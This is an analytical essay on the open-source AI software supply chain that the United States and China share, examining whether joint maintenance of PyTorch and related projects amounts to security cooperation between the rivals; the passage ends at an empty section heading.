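# Securing the open-source AI software that the United States and China share

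## The software that American and Chinese AI developers share

Companies in the United States and China compete to build the best artificial intelligence, but they build it on much of the same software. Most of that software is open source, meaning anyone may read, use, change and share the code. Programmers in both countries download it from the same projects, report faults to the same people and install the same corrected versions. An AI system's software supply chain is everything that goes into the finished program and the people and machines that deliver it, and much of it spans both countries. A mistake in a shared part exposes both countries, so both are protected by hardening, which means changing software or its delivery to make it more difficult to attack.

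### One installation in two cities

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco and another in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, each want to run a chatbot on their company's own machines. Both will install PyTorch, download a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and serve it to colleagues on Nvidia chips.

PyTorch is a framework, a large body of ready-made code for building and running neural networks. Programmers who use it don't have to write separate instructions for each kind of chip. Facebook, now Meta, started the project and in 2022 handed it to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the American non-profit Linux Foundation. The project's maintainers have the authority to accept changes and publish new versions.

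Both engineers type the same short command. In San Francisco the installer, pip, contacts PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers download packages. Another American non-profit, the Python Software Foundation, runs it. In Hangzhou pip will often contact a mirror instead, a copy of PyPI that a Chinese university or cloud company controls and keeps up to date. The files on the mirror should match the originals exactly. An engineer at Alibaba might install Alibaba Cloud's own distribution of PyTorch, which the PyTorch Foundation mentioned when the company joined in 2026. That version closely follows the original project, which programmers call the upstream.

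PyTorch needs other packages, called dependencies, to run, and some of those have dependencies of their own. A package's developers list its dependencies, often with a range of acceptable versions, and pip uses these lists to download them all. On an ordinary Linux machine, PyTorch's dependencies include several packages of Nvidia's compiled code. Neither engineer chose these packages by name, and few engineers could list them.

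The next piece is vLLM, a serving engine that loads a model into the chip's memory, groups requests from many users so that the chip stays busy, and returns the answers. The two paths are the same at this step. vLLM also belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, as do Ray and DeepSpeed, which spread work across many machines. More than 250 organisations in China contribute to the foundation's projects, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), so the engineer in San Francisco is very likely running some code that a Chinese company wrote.

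The two engineers get their models from different places. The San Francisco engineer uses Hugging Face, an American company that runs a public hub for storing and downloading trained models. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million models on the hub in its spring review. The Hangzhou engineer uses Alibaba's hub, ModelScope, because mainland networks block Hugging Face. The newsletter chinapolicy puts ModelScope at only around 170,000 models, but Alibaba publishes Qwen on both hubs and decides what goes into the files on each. Those files consist mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. "Open-weight" describes such a model more exactly than "open source", because outsiders get the weights without the training data they would need to reproduce them. Some older file formats can also carry runnable code, a risk that Safetensors, a newer format, was designed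 to remove.

When a colleague types the first question, vLLM calls PyTorch, PyTorch calls Nvidia's CUDA libraries, and the libraries drive the chip. The engineers in Hangzhou and San Francisco may have different chips, because American export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced products out of China, but both chips need Nvidia's driver and libraries.

### The closed layer

Unlike the rest of this stack, most of CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on graphics chips, is not open source. Its driver lets the operating system control the chip, its runtime starts jobs and moves data to and from it, and its libraries supply fast routines for the operations, such as matrix multiplication, that make up most of a language model's computation.

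Nvidia publishes the source code of some pieces. Its list of open projects includes NCCL, which passes data between chips; CUTLASS, a collection of templates for fast matrix routines; and the part of its Linux driver that runs inside the core of the operating system. The rest comes mainly as compiled code, which a computer can execute but a person can hardly read. A reader of the Linux news site LWN, cypherpunks2 (2025), wrote in *Open Source?* that the closed parts include the main driver library and the runtime, and that Nvidia had moved the code for low-level control of the chip out of the driver and into a closed file, which the computer loads onto the chip. This is only a comment under an article, but it explains how Nvidia can publish a driver and still keep the most sensitive part of its work private.

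Every CUDA user accepts NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence for the toolkit. Users may not decompile or reverse engineer the software, and they may modify only the sample code. Nvidia supplies patches "at its option" and limits its total liability to ten dollars. Developers may use the toolkit only to write applications for Nvidia chips. Nvidia may end the licence if it decides to stop providing the software in a particular country.

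Suppose the Hangzhou engineer finds a security flaw in PyTorch. She can read the faulty code, write a fix and submit it to the maintainers, and she can run her own corrected copy while she waits for them. If the flaw is in CUDA, she can only report it to Nvidia and wait. She also cannot rebuild CUDA's libraries from source to check that her copy matches what Nvidia's engineers wrote. The engineer in San Francisco faces the same limits. Programmers from both countries can work together to secure most of the stack, but this layer is repaired by Nvidia, an American company, and everyone else has to trust its work.

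### How far each country depends on the other

Chinese AI developers have long relied on American frameworks. In 2019 the South China Morning Post's *China's reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions* reported that nearly all small and medium-sized Chinese AI companies depended on them. PaddlePaddle, the alternative from the search company Baidu, then had 264 direct contributors on the code-hosting site GitHub, compared with more than 1,000 for PyTorch. One investor complained to the newspaper that Chinese companies used open-source software but gave less back.

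That complaint is out of date, as the 250 contributing organisations show, and two Chinese companies joined the PyTorch Foundation's governing board in September 2026. But the reliance remains. In 2026 chinapolicy estimated that PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow together accounted for about 64% of Chinese developer use, with PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore at around 11% each. These figures understate how much software the two countries share, because a developer who switches from PyTorch to PaddlePaddle still writes in Python, installs Python packages and, on an Nvidia machine, needs CUDA.

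Reliance on CUDA is harder to measure, and it may be changing separately from reliance on PyTorch. Developers optimise most models for Nvidia chips, as Hugging Face observed, but Chinese laboratories now also release models with explicit support for Chinese chips. Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon are working to make PyTorch run as well on their own chips as on Nvidia's. If they succeed, a Chinese company could stop using CUDA without having to replace PyTorch.

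The United States relies on China mainly for models, and estimates of the Chinese share of model use vary with what they count. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times and the American ones 723 million times. Of the new derivatives (adapted versions of existing models) that developers made in February, 70% were based on Chinese models. Hugging Face counted downloads of all kinds of models, not only language models, and found a Chinese share of 41% over the past year.

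Both counts are worldwide, so neither isolates American use, and Hugging Face adds that people tend to use models most in the region that produced them. Downloads are also a crude measure of use, because an automated test that fetches the same small model every hour is counted each time, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for a year is counted once. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems, and their count leaves out ModelScope. Companies' own totals need even more caution. Alibaba announced more than three billion Qwen downloads in August 2026, but TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* pointed out that Hugging Face had recorded 2.05 billion for the year.

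Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. From it the firm estimated that 89% of what American businesses spend on open models goes to Chinese ones, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot, took 61%, while Qwen, which dominates the download counts, took 3%. Qwen's share is probably low because people run its many small models on their own machines but pay a hosting company to run very large ones like Kimi.

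The 89% is a share of a small sum. The same article puts the monthly use of open models at about 2,900 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that companies charge for, at an average price of 13 cents per million, or roughly $380 million a month. Businesses paid Anthropic, OpenAI and Google $122.7 billion over the year, or about $10 billion a month. If both figures cover the same customers, open models account for only a few percent of their spending.

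Ramp, a company that processes business expenses, also found a small market. Among its customers that buy AI, the share paying for model-serving platforms, which rent out access to open and Chinese models, rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). In June, 96.4% of the businesses paying for these platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Ramp calls its measure an imperfect proxy. It can overcount the use of Chinese models because the platforms also offer American open models, and it can undercount it because it misses companies that download Qwen and run it on their own servers.

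Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* noted that Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, trained its Composer model from a large Chinese one. A business that pays for Cursor may therefore depend on Chinese work without buying anything from a Chinese company. Researchers also often choose Chinese models. Among papers that used only one family of models, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, and Qwen alone about half. Most American businesses, then, do not knowingly buy Chinese models, but American developers who want an open model very often end up with a Chinese one.

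The two dependences differ in kind as well as size. A copy of Qwen already downloaded in the United States will still work next year, whatever Alibaba or the Chinese government decides. PyTorch changes constantly, and a company that loses access to new versions loses the fixes in them. In 2021, Wang Xiaodong, then at China's National Information Centre, raised the concern that sanctions could cut Chinese users off from upstream updates overnight, according to a summary by chinapolicy.

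### Accidents, tampering and the reach of one release

Software can harm its users through vulnerabilities or tampering. A vulnerability is a flaw, usually accidental, that an attacker can use. For example, a programmer working on a serving engine might forget to check the size of incoming requests, and an attacker could then crash the server with an oversized one. Such a flaw may go unnoticed for years. Tampering means secretly altering code, a package or a model in order to harm its users. An attacker might, for instance, take over a maintainer's account and publish a version that steals passwords. If the alteration adds a hidden function that gives the attacker access or control, it is called a backdoor.

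The usual defences against vulnerabilities and tampering conflict. Installing the corrected version at once protects users from a known vulnerability. But the newest version may itself have been tampered with, and waiting a few days gives others time to notice. It can also be hard to tell an accidental vulnerability from deliberate tampering, because a skilled attacker will make a backdoor look like an ordinary mistake.

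Either kind of fault can spread widely from a single release. Gao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI*, used the records of every package on PyPI in November 2021 to trace which ones depended on PyTorch, directly or through other packages. The Peking University team found a supply chain of 3,278 packages. One of them, torchvision, which provides tools for working with images, had 943 packages depending on it. The researchers checked whether a sample of 338 packages still used the dependencies they listed, and 334 did. They recommended that security work start with the packages that many others depend on.

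Each of those packages has its own users, many of them companies with customers. If an author has listed a range of acceptable versions, pip normally installs the newest one in that range. Many companies also have automated systems that rebuild their software from fresh downloads every night or after every change. A bad version uploaded to PyPI in the morning can be inside thousands of organisations by the next day, and the mirrors will have copied it to Hangzhou as well.

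Models spread in a similar way. The 200 most popular models on Hugging Face, about 0.01% of the total, account for almost half of all downloads. TNW reported 151,448 derivatives of Qwen on the site. A fault in a popular base model may pass into the versions that others make from it.

Fixes travel by the same routes. When a maintainer accepts a fix to PyTorch, it goes through PyPI to users in San Francisco, through a mirror to users in Hangzhou, and into Alibaba's own version once its engineers merge it. The fix protects whoever installs it, and the person who wrote it can't choose which country they are in. The question is whether such work is a form of security cooperation between the two rivals, and whether they could deliberately do more of it. On one view, Americans and Chinese who maintain the same code are already cooperating on security, whatever their governments call it. On another,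 each company repairs the software it uses for its own sake, and the benefit to its rival is a side effect. On a third, shared code is mainly a danger, because it gives each country a way into the other's systems.

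## The view that rivals already cooperate by maintaining common code

American and Chinese engineers work on the same software, but whether they are cooperating on security depends partly on what "cooperation" means. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses the term to cover both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals, each independently and in parallel. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union declared common intentions for AI but began no joint work. Collaboration means that the parties pursue shared goals jointly, as in the paper's example of a testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together.

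Bucknall and colleagues write about AI safety research, but they use the word "cooperation" broadly enough to include software maintenance. Their examples of cooperation between the United States and China include scientists who write papers together and the laboratory that Microsoft set up in China in 1998. They add that companies may work with firms in a rival country simply to keep their products compatible.

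People who hold this view also count one-sided help as cooperation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation, because an accident on the Soviet side would have endangered Americans too. An American company does something similar when it fixes PyTorch to protect itself and so also protects Alibaba. The comparison is imperfect, since American officials chose to help the Soviet Union in particular, while a programmer who publishes a fix gives it to everybody.

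Even these broad definitions don't count a shared interest alone as cooperation. If a bank in Chicago and a bank in Shanghai install the same corrected version on the same day, they have a common interest, but they haven't agreed on anything or worked together. Supporting the view that rivals already cooperate therefore requires evidence of agreement or joint work, and the work has to concern security.

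### What a seat at the PyTorch Foundation decides

Agreement is the easier of the two to find, because companies sign a contract. Under the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, which contains the charter in force since January 2026, members join a fund set up to raise and spend money for open-source projects in the PyTorch community. A Platinum member pays $350,000 a year, commits for two years, and appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical advisory council. Gold members pay $150,000 and collectively get one board seat for every three Gold members, with a minimum of one seat. Small companies can join for $5,000.

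Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in October 2023 at the top level, then called Premier, and sent Fred Li, who runs its open-source development for computing, to the board (PyTorch Foundation, 2023). Huawei is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods, software or technology, but US export rules leave room for joint work on published code. In September 2026, Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon became Platinum members, and Ant Group, the company behind the Alipay payment service, became a Gold member. Alibaba Cloud named a vice president, Junhua Wang, to the board and an engineer, Tao Ma, to the council. If Huawei has kept its top-level membership, the four companies together pay about $1.2 million a year at list prices. They are a small minority of the foundation's members, who numbered 33 before the three newest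 joined.

The board approves the budget, elects officers and looks after trademarks and marketing. Each representative has one vote. A simple majority decides most matters, but removing PyTorch's lead maintainer takes four-fifths. According to the Linux Foundation's *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (2025), Meta began with 1.2 times as many votes as the other members' representatives combined. Its allotment later fell to 0.8 times their total, and then to a single vote in September 2025. Alibaba Cloud therefore joined with the same formal voting power as Meta.

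None of these votes is about code. The charter keeps the board out of technical management, which includes the rules for contributions, the choice of maintainers and the software's licence. The technical council coordinates the foundation's projects, develops a common technical vision and recommends where money should go. Seats on both bodies don't give a company the power to approve a patch or publish a release. For that it needs an engineer whom the maintainers trust, and it can have one without joining the foundation.

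The charter requires members to encourage participation by any qualified organisation "regardless of competitive interests", and it lets the board exclude a member only on reasonable grounds that apply to everyone. By signing it, American and Chinese companies have accepted one another as partners in maintaining PyTorch and have agreed to share some of the cost. This is coordination as Bucknall and colleagues define it, but only loosely coordination on security, because the charter sets aside no money for security. Outsiders also have little way to learn how often security is discussed. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) promised transparent and open decisions, but board meetings are private unless a majority votes otherwise.

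### Security work among the other work

Most of what the Chinese members have promised concerns hardware. Huawei joined to make PyTorch run well on its Ascend chips. Alibaba Cloud offered its experience with compilers, with chips from several makers and with keeping very large systems stable. The Linux Foundation described Cambricon as "hardening" part of PyTorch, but the word there means making the framework work equally well with any company's chips. Ant Group came closest to addressing security, with a talk at the foundation's Shanghai conference on building a secure environment for running AI agents, but the tools it discussed, Kubernetes Agent Sandbox and Kata Containers, are not PyTorch projects. The count of more than 250 contributing Chinese organisations doesn't separate security fixes from new features or spelling corrections.

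The foundation's working groups show a similar balance. According to the PyTorch Foundation's *Working Groups*, the group that helps chip makers test their products with PyTorch meets bi-weekly, and Huawei says it helped to start that group. The security group, which reviews advisories and recommends good practice, meets "as needed". Anyone with PyTorch experience may join it, so an engineer from Huawei or Alibaba doesn't need a Platinum membership. Only Platinum and Gold members may join the group that runs the machines on which PyTorch's developers automatically build and test each change. Its stated task is to keep those machines running and spread them over several cloud companies, but its work also affects security, because an attacker who controlled the machines could tamper with the finished software.

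At least one employee of a Chinese company has clearly made PyTorch safer. Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found that a malicious model file could run commands on the computer that loaded it, even when the user had turned on a setting that PyTorch's documentation described as safe. OSV (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, credits him with the discovery. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.3 on the usual ten-point scale. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 had already fixed it when the advisory came out in April 2025.

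Zhou found the flaw and PyTorch's developers released the repair, which meets the definition of collaboration on a small scale. Americans who loaded a stranger's model with PyTorch 2.6.0 were safer because of work by Zhou, an Alibaba employee. The speakers' notes for *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a conference talk about the flaw by Zhou and Song, also list Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle among the companies whose products Zhou had helped to secure.

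Alibaba Cloud joined the foundation more than a year after the advisory, so Zhou's work did not depend on a board seat. This supports the view in one way, because it shows that engineers can cooperate on security without any arrangement between their companies. It also means that membership figures are a poor measure of such cooperation. Checking who employed each person credited in the advisories for PyTorch, vLLM and similar projects would measure it better. One case proves that Chinese researchers can report serious flaws and get them fixed, but it doesn't show how often they do so.

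### How competing companies divide the work

*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) examines how companies cooperate and compete at the same time, which management researchers call "co-opetition". The researchers, from Oxford and three universities in Beijing, studied PyTorch, Google's TensorFlow, and Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for downloading and adapting models. They collected every commit, or recorded change to the code, up to 12 September 2022, just before Meta handed PyTorch to the new foundation. Identifying contributors' employers was slow, because work email addresses were enough for only 37% of PyTorch's contributors. The researchers also searched GitHub profiles and the web, sometimes for ten minutes per person, and left out anyone with fewer than five commits.

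| Project | Host company | Host's share of commits | Host's share of lines of code | Companies taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Meta | 84% | 84% | 66 |
| TensorFlow | Google | 85% | 34% | 167 |
| Transformers | Hugging Face | 91% | 94% | 75 |

The host company did most of the work in all three projects, but its competitors also contributed. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google are among PyTorch's ten largest corporate contributors. No Chinese company is, though Huawei reached the top ten in TensorFlow, with about 1% of the commits and 2% of the lines.

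Osborne and colleagues counted two companies as collaborating when their employees changed the same file during one release cycle. By this measure, Nvidia had collaborated with 78% of the other companies in the PyTorch network, and Huawei with 33% of those in TensorFlow. This measure is broad, since two engineers can edit a file weeks apart without ever communicating. An earlier study of OpenStack, a cloud-computing project, described companies that contribute to the same project without explicit coordination as collaborating "passively", and much of the shared editing may be passive in this sense. Under the definitions of Bucknall and colleagues, passive work would count as cooperation only if the companies had at least acknowledged a common goal.

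Osborne and colleagues wrote to 350 contributors who worked outside the host companies and interviewed the ten who agreed to talk. Some of their work was strategic. One engineer attended regular private meetings in which a chip maker and Meta's PyTorch team discussed coming releases and priorities. Rivalry was open in this work. When a fault in AMD's code delayed the engineer's team, the team urged Meta to confine AMD to its own part of the codebase. Other work had little to do with company strategy. Four of the ten had contributed to fix faults they had run into at work, and several didn't regard contributors from competing companies as competitors.

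Repairing a security flaw is usually more like that last kind of work than like a negotiation over chip support. Everybody who runs the code wants the flaw gone, and a chip maker gains no sales by leaving it in. The study gives some reason to expect rivals to cooperate more readily on security than on features, although it didn't examine security fixes separately. It also mostly concerns competition among American companies, and engineers who ignore the rivalry between Nvidia and AMD may feel less free to ignore a rivalry between the United States and China.

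The study also helps explain why companies want a neutral foundation. One interviewee's start-up stopped contributing to Hugging Face's projects after Hugging Face put a restrictive licence on one of its programs without consulting contributors. A foundation makes such surprises less likely, and Chinese companies contributing to American projects have more reason than most to fear them. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, studied how Meta's control of PyTorch had affected other companies' willingness to contribute. According to Osborne and colleagues' summary of the results, chip makers contributed more after Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation and Meta contributed less, with no significant net increase. Neutral ownership seems to have spread the work among more companies without increasing the total.

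### Hardening as a public good

Economists call something a public good if it benefits everyone who uses it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A safer version of PyTorch fits this description well. Public goods tend to attract free riders, who enjoy the benefit and leave the effort to others. Varian pointed out in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that how much effort people make depends on whether a system's reliability is determined by the total effort, the weakest contributor or the best one. Hardening includes tasks of all three kinds, and each kind has different consequences for two rivals.

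Suppose, for example, that a secure framework is worth 10 to an American company and 4 to a Chinese one, and that a unit of effort costs either company 1. The chance that the framework withstands attack is 1 − e^(−E), where E is the effort that counts. The first unit raises the chance from zero to 63%, the second raises it to 86%, and each further unit adds less. Each company keeps adding effort as long as a little more brings it more than it costs.

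The success of a search for vulnerabilities in PyTorch depends on total effort, because each additional searcher may find something the others missed, so E is the sum of the two companies' efforts. The Chinese company would stop once the total reached 1.4, but the American company would continue to 2.3. Knowing this, the Chinese company does nothing, and the American company supplies all 2.3 units, which gives a 90% chance of safety. If the two had weighed their benefits together, they would have chosen 2.6. The prediction is that the company with the most at stake does nearly all the work and that the total falls somewhat short of what the two would choose together.

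Meta's 84% share of commits seems to fit this pattern, though the figure covers commits of every kind, and Meta had other reasons to keep control of its own project. Alibaba's behaviour is also consistent with the model, given its stake in PyTorch. Its cloud business runs the software for its own services and for customers, so it has good reason to pay people like Zhou to look for flaws.

Protecting the accounts that can publish a release depends on the weakest contributor. If five maintainers can publish and one has a poor password, the other four's care does little to stop an attacker. E is therefore the smaller of the two companies' efforts. The Chinese company won't go beyond 1.4 units, and the American company gains nothing by exceeding that, so both stop at or below 1.4 and the chance of safety is at most 75%. Neither can free ride, because a company that neglects its own accounts loses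 the protection itself, but the company that cares less sets the level for both. Together they would do best at about 1.9 units each, and the American company would be better off even if it paid for part of the Chinese company's extra effort.

Designing a safer file format depends on the best contributor, because a second good design adds little. One example is Safetensors, which Hugging Face contributed to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). E now equals the larger of the two companies' efforts, so one company does all the work, and it need not be the one with more to gain. If the Chinese company has already produced a format that gives 75% safety, the American company is better off accepting it than starting over. Free riding does little harm once the format exists, but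 before then each company may wait for the other to build it.

These cases support the view unevenly. A company can search for flaws or design a format by itself, and its rival benefits without contributing. But if a maintainer in Hangzhou and another in San Francisco can both publish the same package, each company's safety depends on how carefully the other protects its accounts, so both must act to improve security. In account security, joint hardening comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by security cooperation. The foundation's fees, which every member must pay, can partly remedy free riding on the other tasks, but only if the board spends some of the money on security.

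### Attackers hostile to both countries

Rivals have a further reason to cooperate when a third party attacks them both. Bucknall and colleagues write that countries usually cooperate partly because they face risks none of them can manage alone, and they mention international criminal groups in particular. A thief who tampers with a popular Python package can steal cryptocurrency from Chinese and American companies alike. A registry employee who removes the package protects users in both countries, provided the Chinese mirrors also remove their copies.

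Some of these attackers work for a state. In August 2026, Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, TechRadar). Amazon warned that generative AI was helping the attackers hide malicious code in trusted software that millions of developers use every week. The American and Chinese companies that depend on such software have no reason to want these attacks to succeed.

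The argument infers from Chinese companies' use of the same packages that they are in danger, but a count of Chinese victims would be better evidence. Attackers can also write malicious code that stays inactive in chosen countries. North Korea is China's treaty ally, so Chinese officials may be reluctant to join the United States in a public campaign against North Korean hackers, even if Alibaba's engineers would be glad to see them stopped. Cooperating against ordinary criminals raises fewer diplomatic difficulties. The two governments have already made agreements to jointly combat money laundering through cryptocurrency, which is one part of those criminals' business.

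## The view that this is self-interest, not security cooperation

A sceptic can accept that Ji'an Zhou of Alibaba made PyTorch safer for Americans and still deny that rivals cooperated. Alibaba runs PyTorch and wants it secure, and PyTorch's developers want working software. Each acted in its own interest, and the other happened to benefit. Bucknall and colleagues would count this as cooperation because their definition covers any joint work towards a shared goal, but scholars of international relations use a stricter one.

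### Harmony and cooperation

In *After Hegemony*, a book about how governments manage trade and money, Keohane (1984) distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each party's policy, pursued without regard for the others, already helps the others reach their goals, so nobody has to change course or even talk. Without harmony, the parties cooperate if they try to adjust their conduct to one another's objectives and succeed, while discord results if nobody tries.

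Governments can act out of self-interest and still cooperate. Keohane assumed that cooperating governments pursue their own interests throughout, and he thought that cooperation arises only where those interests conflict or might conflict. To show that there was no cooperation, a sceptic has to show that neither government changed its conduct to accommodate the other.

In the earlier example of two companies searching PyTorch for flaws, the American company does all the work for its own reasons and the Chinese company benefits, which is harmony. Searching further, to the level that is best for the two companies combined, would raise the chance of safety from 90% to 93%. The extra work would cost the American company 0.34 and bring it only 0.29, so it stops short, although the Chinese company would gain 0.11. If the Chinese company offered to cover the American company's loss of 0.05 and the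 search continued, the two would be cooperating in Keohane's sense. In this example, most of the protection comes from harmony, and cooperation adds a little.

### What would happen without the rival

One way to tell whether anyone changed course because of a rival is to ask what they would have done if the rival did not exist. If they would have acted the same way, the rival's wishes played no part. A difference would not be enough to show cooperation, because people also change their behavior to harm a rival.

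Companies would make ordinary repairs even if they had no interest in security cooperation. Red Hat, an American company that includes vLLM in its products, had to respond to a flaw in an experimental feature that passes a model's stored intermediate results from one machine to another. In *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025), Red Hat told customers that its products' default settings did not expose them. It would have owed them that information even if nobody in China had ever installed vLLM. Contributing a fix to the shared project is usually self-interested too, since a company that keeps a fix private has to reapply it to every new version.

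Removing the rival would also remove its engineers, and without Zhou the flaw in PyTorch might have gone unfixed for longer. This shows only that Americans gain from Chinese work, which the sceptic does not deny. Zhou would have had the same reasons to report the flaw if Alibaba were a Canadian company.

Early warnings are harder to explain as self-interest. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can exploit it against anyone who has not yet installed the new version. The maintainers' wish to publish therefore conflicts with some users' need for time. Many projects use coordinated disclosure, in which they learn of a flaw privately and prepare a fix before telling the public. Some also warn selected organisations a few days before the public announcement.

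vLLM has such an arrangement. Under vLLM's policy, the maintainers may email organisations that ship or use the software before they release the fix for a flaw of moderate severity or worse, and they judge each applicant separately. When Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, announced the scheme, only distributors of open-source operating systems could join. Eligibility depends on what an organisation does with vLLM, which leaves open whether any Chinese company receives the warnings.

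At least one Chinese company, Huawei, has asked for warnings of this kind from another project. Xen is an open-source program that lets one computer behave like many, and cloud companies build services on it. According to the Xen Project, its developers send early warnings so that members can repair their systems before attackers learn the details. Hosting companies, sellers of Xen-based systems and distributors of operating systems may apply, whatever their size, according to the project's *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted*. In 2015 Huawei applied on behalf of its cloud product and agreed to keep what it learned confidential until publication (Huawei, 2015). Ian Jackson replied for Xen that the application lacked some things the policy required, including a link to a public page inviting people to report flaws to the company, and Huawei sent a revised version.

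Huawei's application does not show that it was admitted, but the terms it accepted amount to an adjustment. A member knows of a flaw for some days before it is published, and promises not to use it against others or leak it. The maintainers adjust as well. Under Xen Project's *Security policy*, they delay publication if the person who found the flaw makes a reasonable request, but publish at once if attackers are already using it. When a Chinese company and a largely Western group of maintainers bind themselves in this way, they cooperate by Keohane's definition.

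The sceptic can still point out that the rivalry has nothing to do with Xen's list, which can include companies from rival countries but exists to get machines repaired. Xen would warn its other members even if Huawei did not exist, and Jackson judged the application by the project's ordinary rules. The developers do not run the list for governments either. In *Suggested changes to the admission policy of the vulnerability pre-disclosure list*, one of them asked what good it would do to tell a national computer emergency team about a flaw that it could not pass on to the users it served.

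Suppose an American intelligence agency knows of a flaw in vLLM and chooses not to use it against a Chinese laboratory. This kind of restraint requires a rival, since without one the agency would have no target. But the agency may have its own reasons for holding back, such as saving the flaw for a more valuable target. It is cooperating only if it holds back because of what China wants or in the hope that China will do the same. Such restraint would be the clearest example of security cooperation, but it is also the one with the least evidence. Governments keep some flaws secret, and outsiders usually can't tell whether an agency has decided not to use a flaw or is waiting to use it later.

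### Companies cannot promise for governments

A sceptic can accept that Huawei and Xen's maintainers cooperated without accepting that China and the United States did. Keohane's general question covers nongovernmental actors, but he reserved "intergovernmental cooperation" for cases where governments coordinate and their policies help their partners as a result. Bucknall and colleagues, who are much more favourable to cooperation, also note that companies may work together for reasons "completely unrelated to broader geopolitical tension".

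The difference matters because the most serious threats may come from the two governments, neither of which signed the PyTorch Foundation's charter. Alibaba can promise to protect its engineers' accounts, but it can't promise that Chinese intelligence officers will leave PyPI alone, and Red Hat can't make such a promise for the National Security Agency. Repairing code also doesn't commit anyone to stop attacking it. A government could welcome the repair of one flaw and exploit another without contradicting anything its companies had agreed to.

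These points are strong, but harmony is less dependable than the sceptic may suppose. Keohane thought it rare in world politics. Even when every country would gain from open trade, he wrote, governments protect influential industries and pass the cost abroad, so countries have to negotiate to keep the common benefit. Shared code has avoided this problem partly because American export rules allow joint work on published software. If Washington or Beijing began to obstruct the exchange of fixes, harmony would no longer be enough, and someone would have to negotiate to restore the exchange.

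Keohane also warned against judging each act in isolation, since each one shapes the expectations and habits that influence later ones. For example, an engineer in Hangzhou who has reported three flaws and seen them fixed knows whom to contact about a fourth. This makes later cooperation easier, but the earlier reports still aren't agreements between states.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

American help with permissive action links, the nuclear locks mentioned earlier, is the usual precedent for making a rival safer on purpose. But the United States did not develop the locks for the Soviet Union's benefit. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, traces the effort to fears that an ally might seize a weapon stationed with allies in Europe, or that a disturbed person might try to fire one. In the White House order *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons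 in NATO* (6 June 1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying suitable devices for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

The United States told the Soviets about the locks afterwards. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a public speech intended partly for Soviet listeners. It is less clear how much technical detail the Soviets received. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs", and that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. A speech could convey the principle that a weapon stays inert until somebody enters the right code, but hardly a blueprint. The precedent is therefore better evidence for sharing an idea than for handing over equipment.

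The test of removing the rival gives different results for the locks and for the speech that explained them. American officials would have wanted locks on nuclear weapons in Europe even if they had had no interest in Soviet safety, but they would not have explained the locks to Moscow, which required setting aside their usual secrecy about nuclear weapons. Their motive was as selfish as Red Hat's, but they changed their conduct with the rival in mind. Keohane allowed for adjustment without bargaining, so the speech can count as a modest act of cooperation even though the Soviets promised nothing in return.

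Open-source programmers rarely face that choice, because they publish by default. PyTorch's maintainers would be closer to McNaughton's position if officials pressed them to keep a fix from Chinese users and they released it anyway.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, applies the precedent to AI. RAND's analysts suggest that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer for its own sake, and that earlier contact between experts can be critical to such help. They also fear that technical help would make Chinese AI more capable as well as safer, and they think it may be wiser to discuss risk management or incident reporting. This concern applies less to most security fixes. Chinese developers already have PyTorch, and fixing a vulnerability in how it loads model files doesn't make a model more capable.

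### Restraint without an agreement

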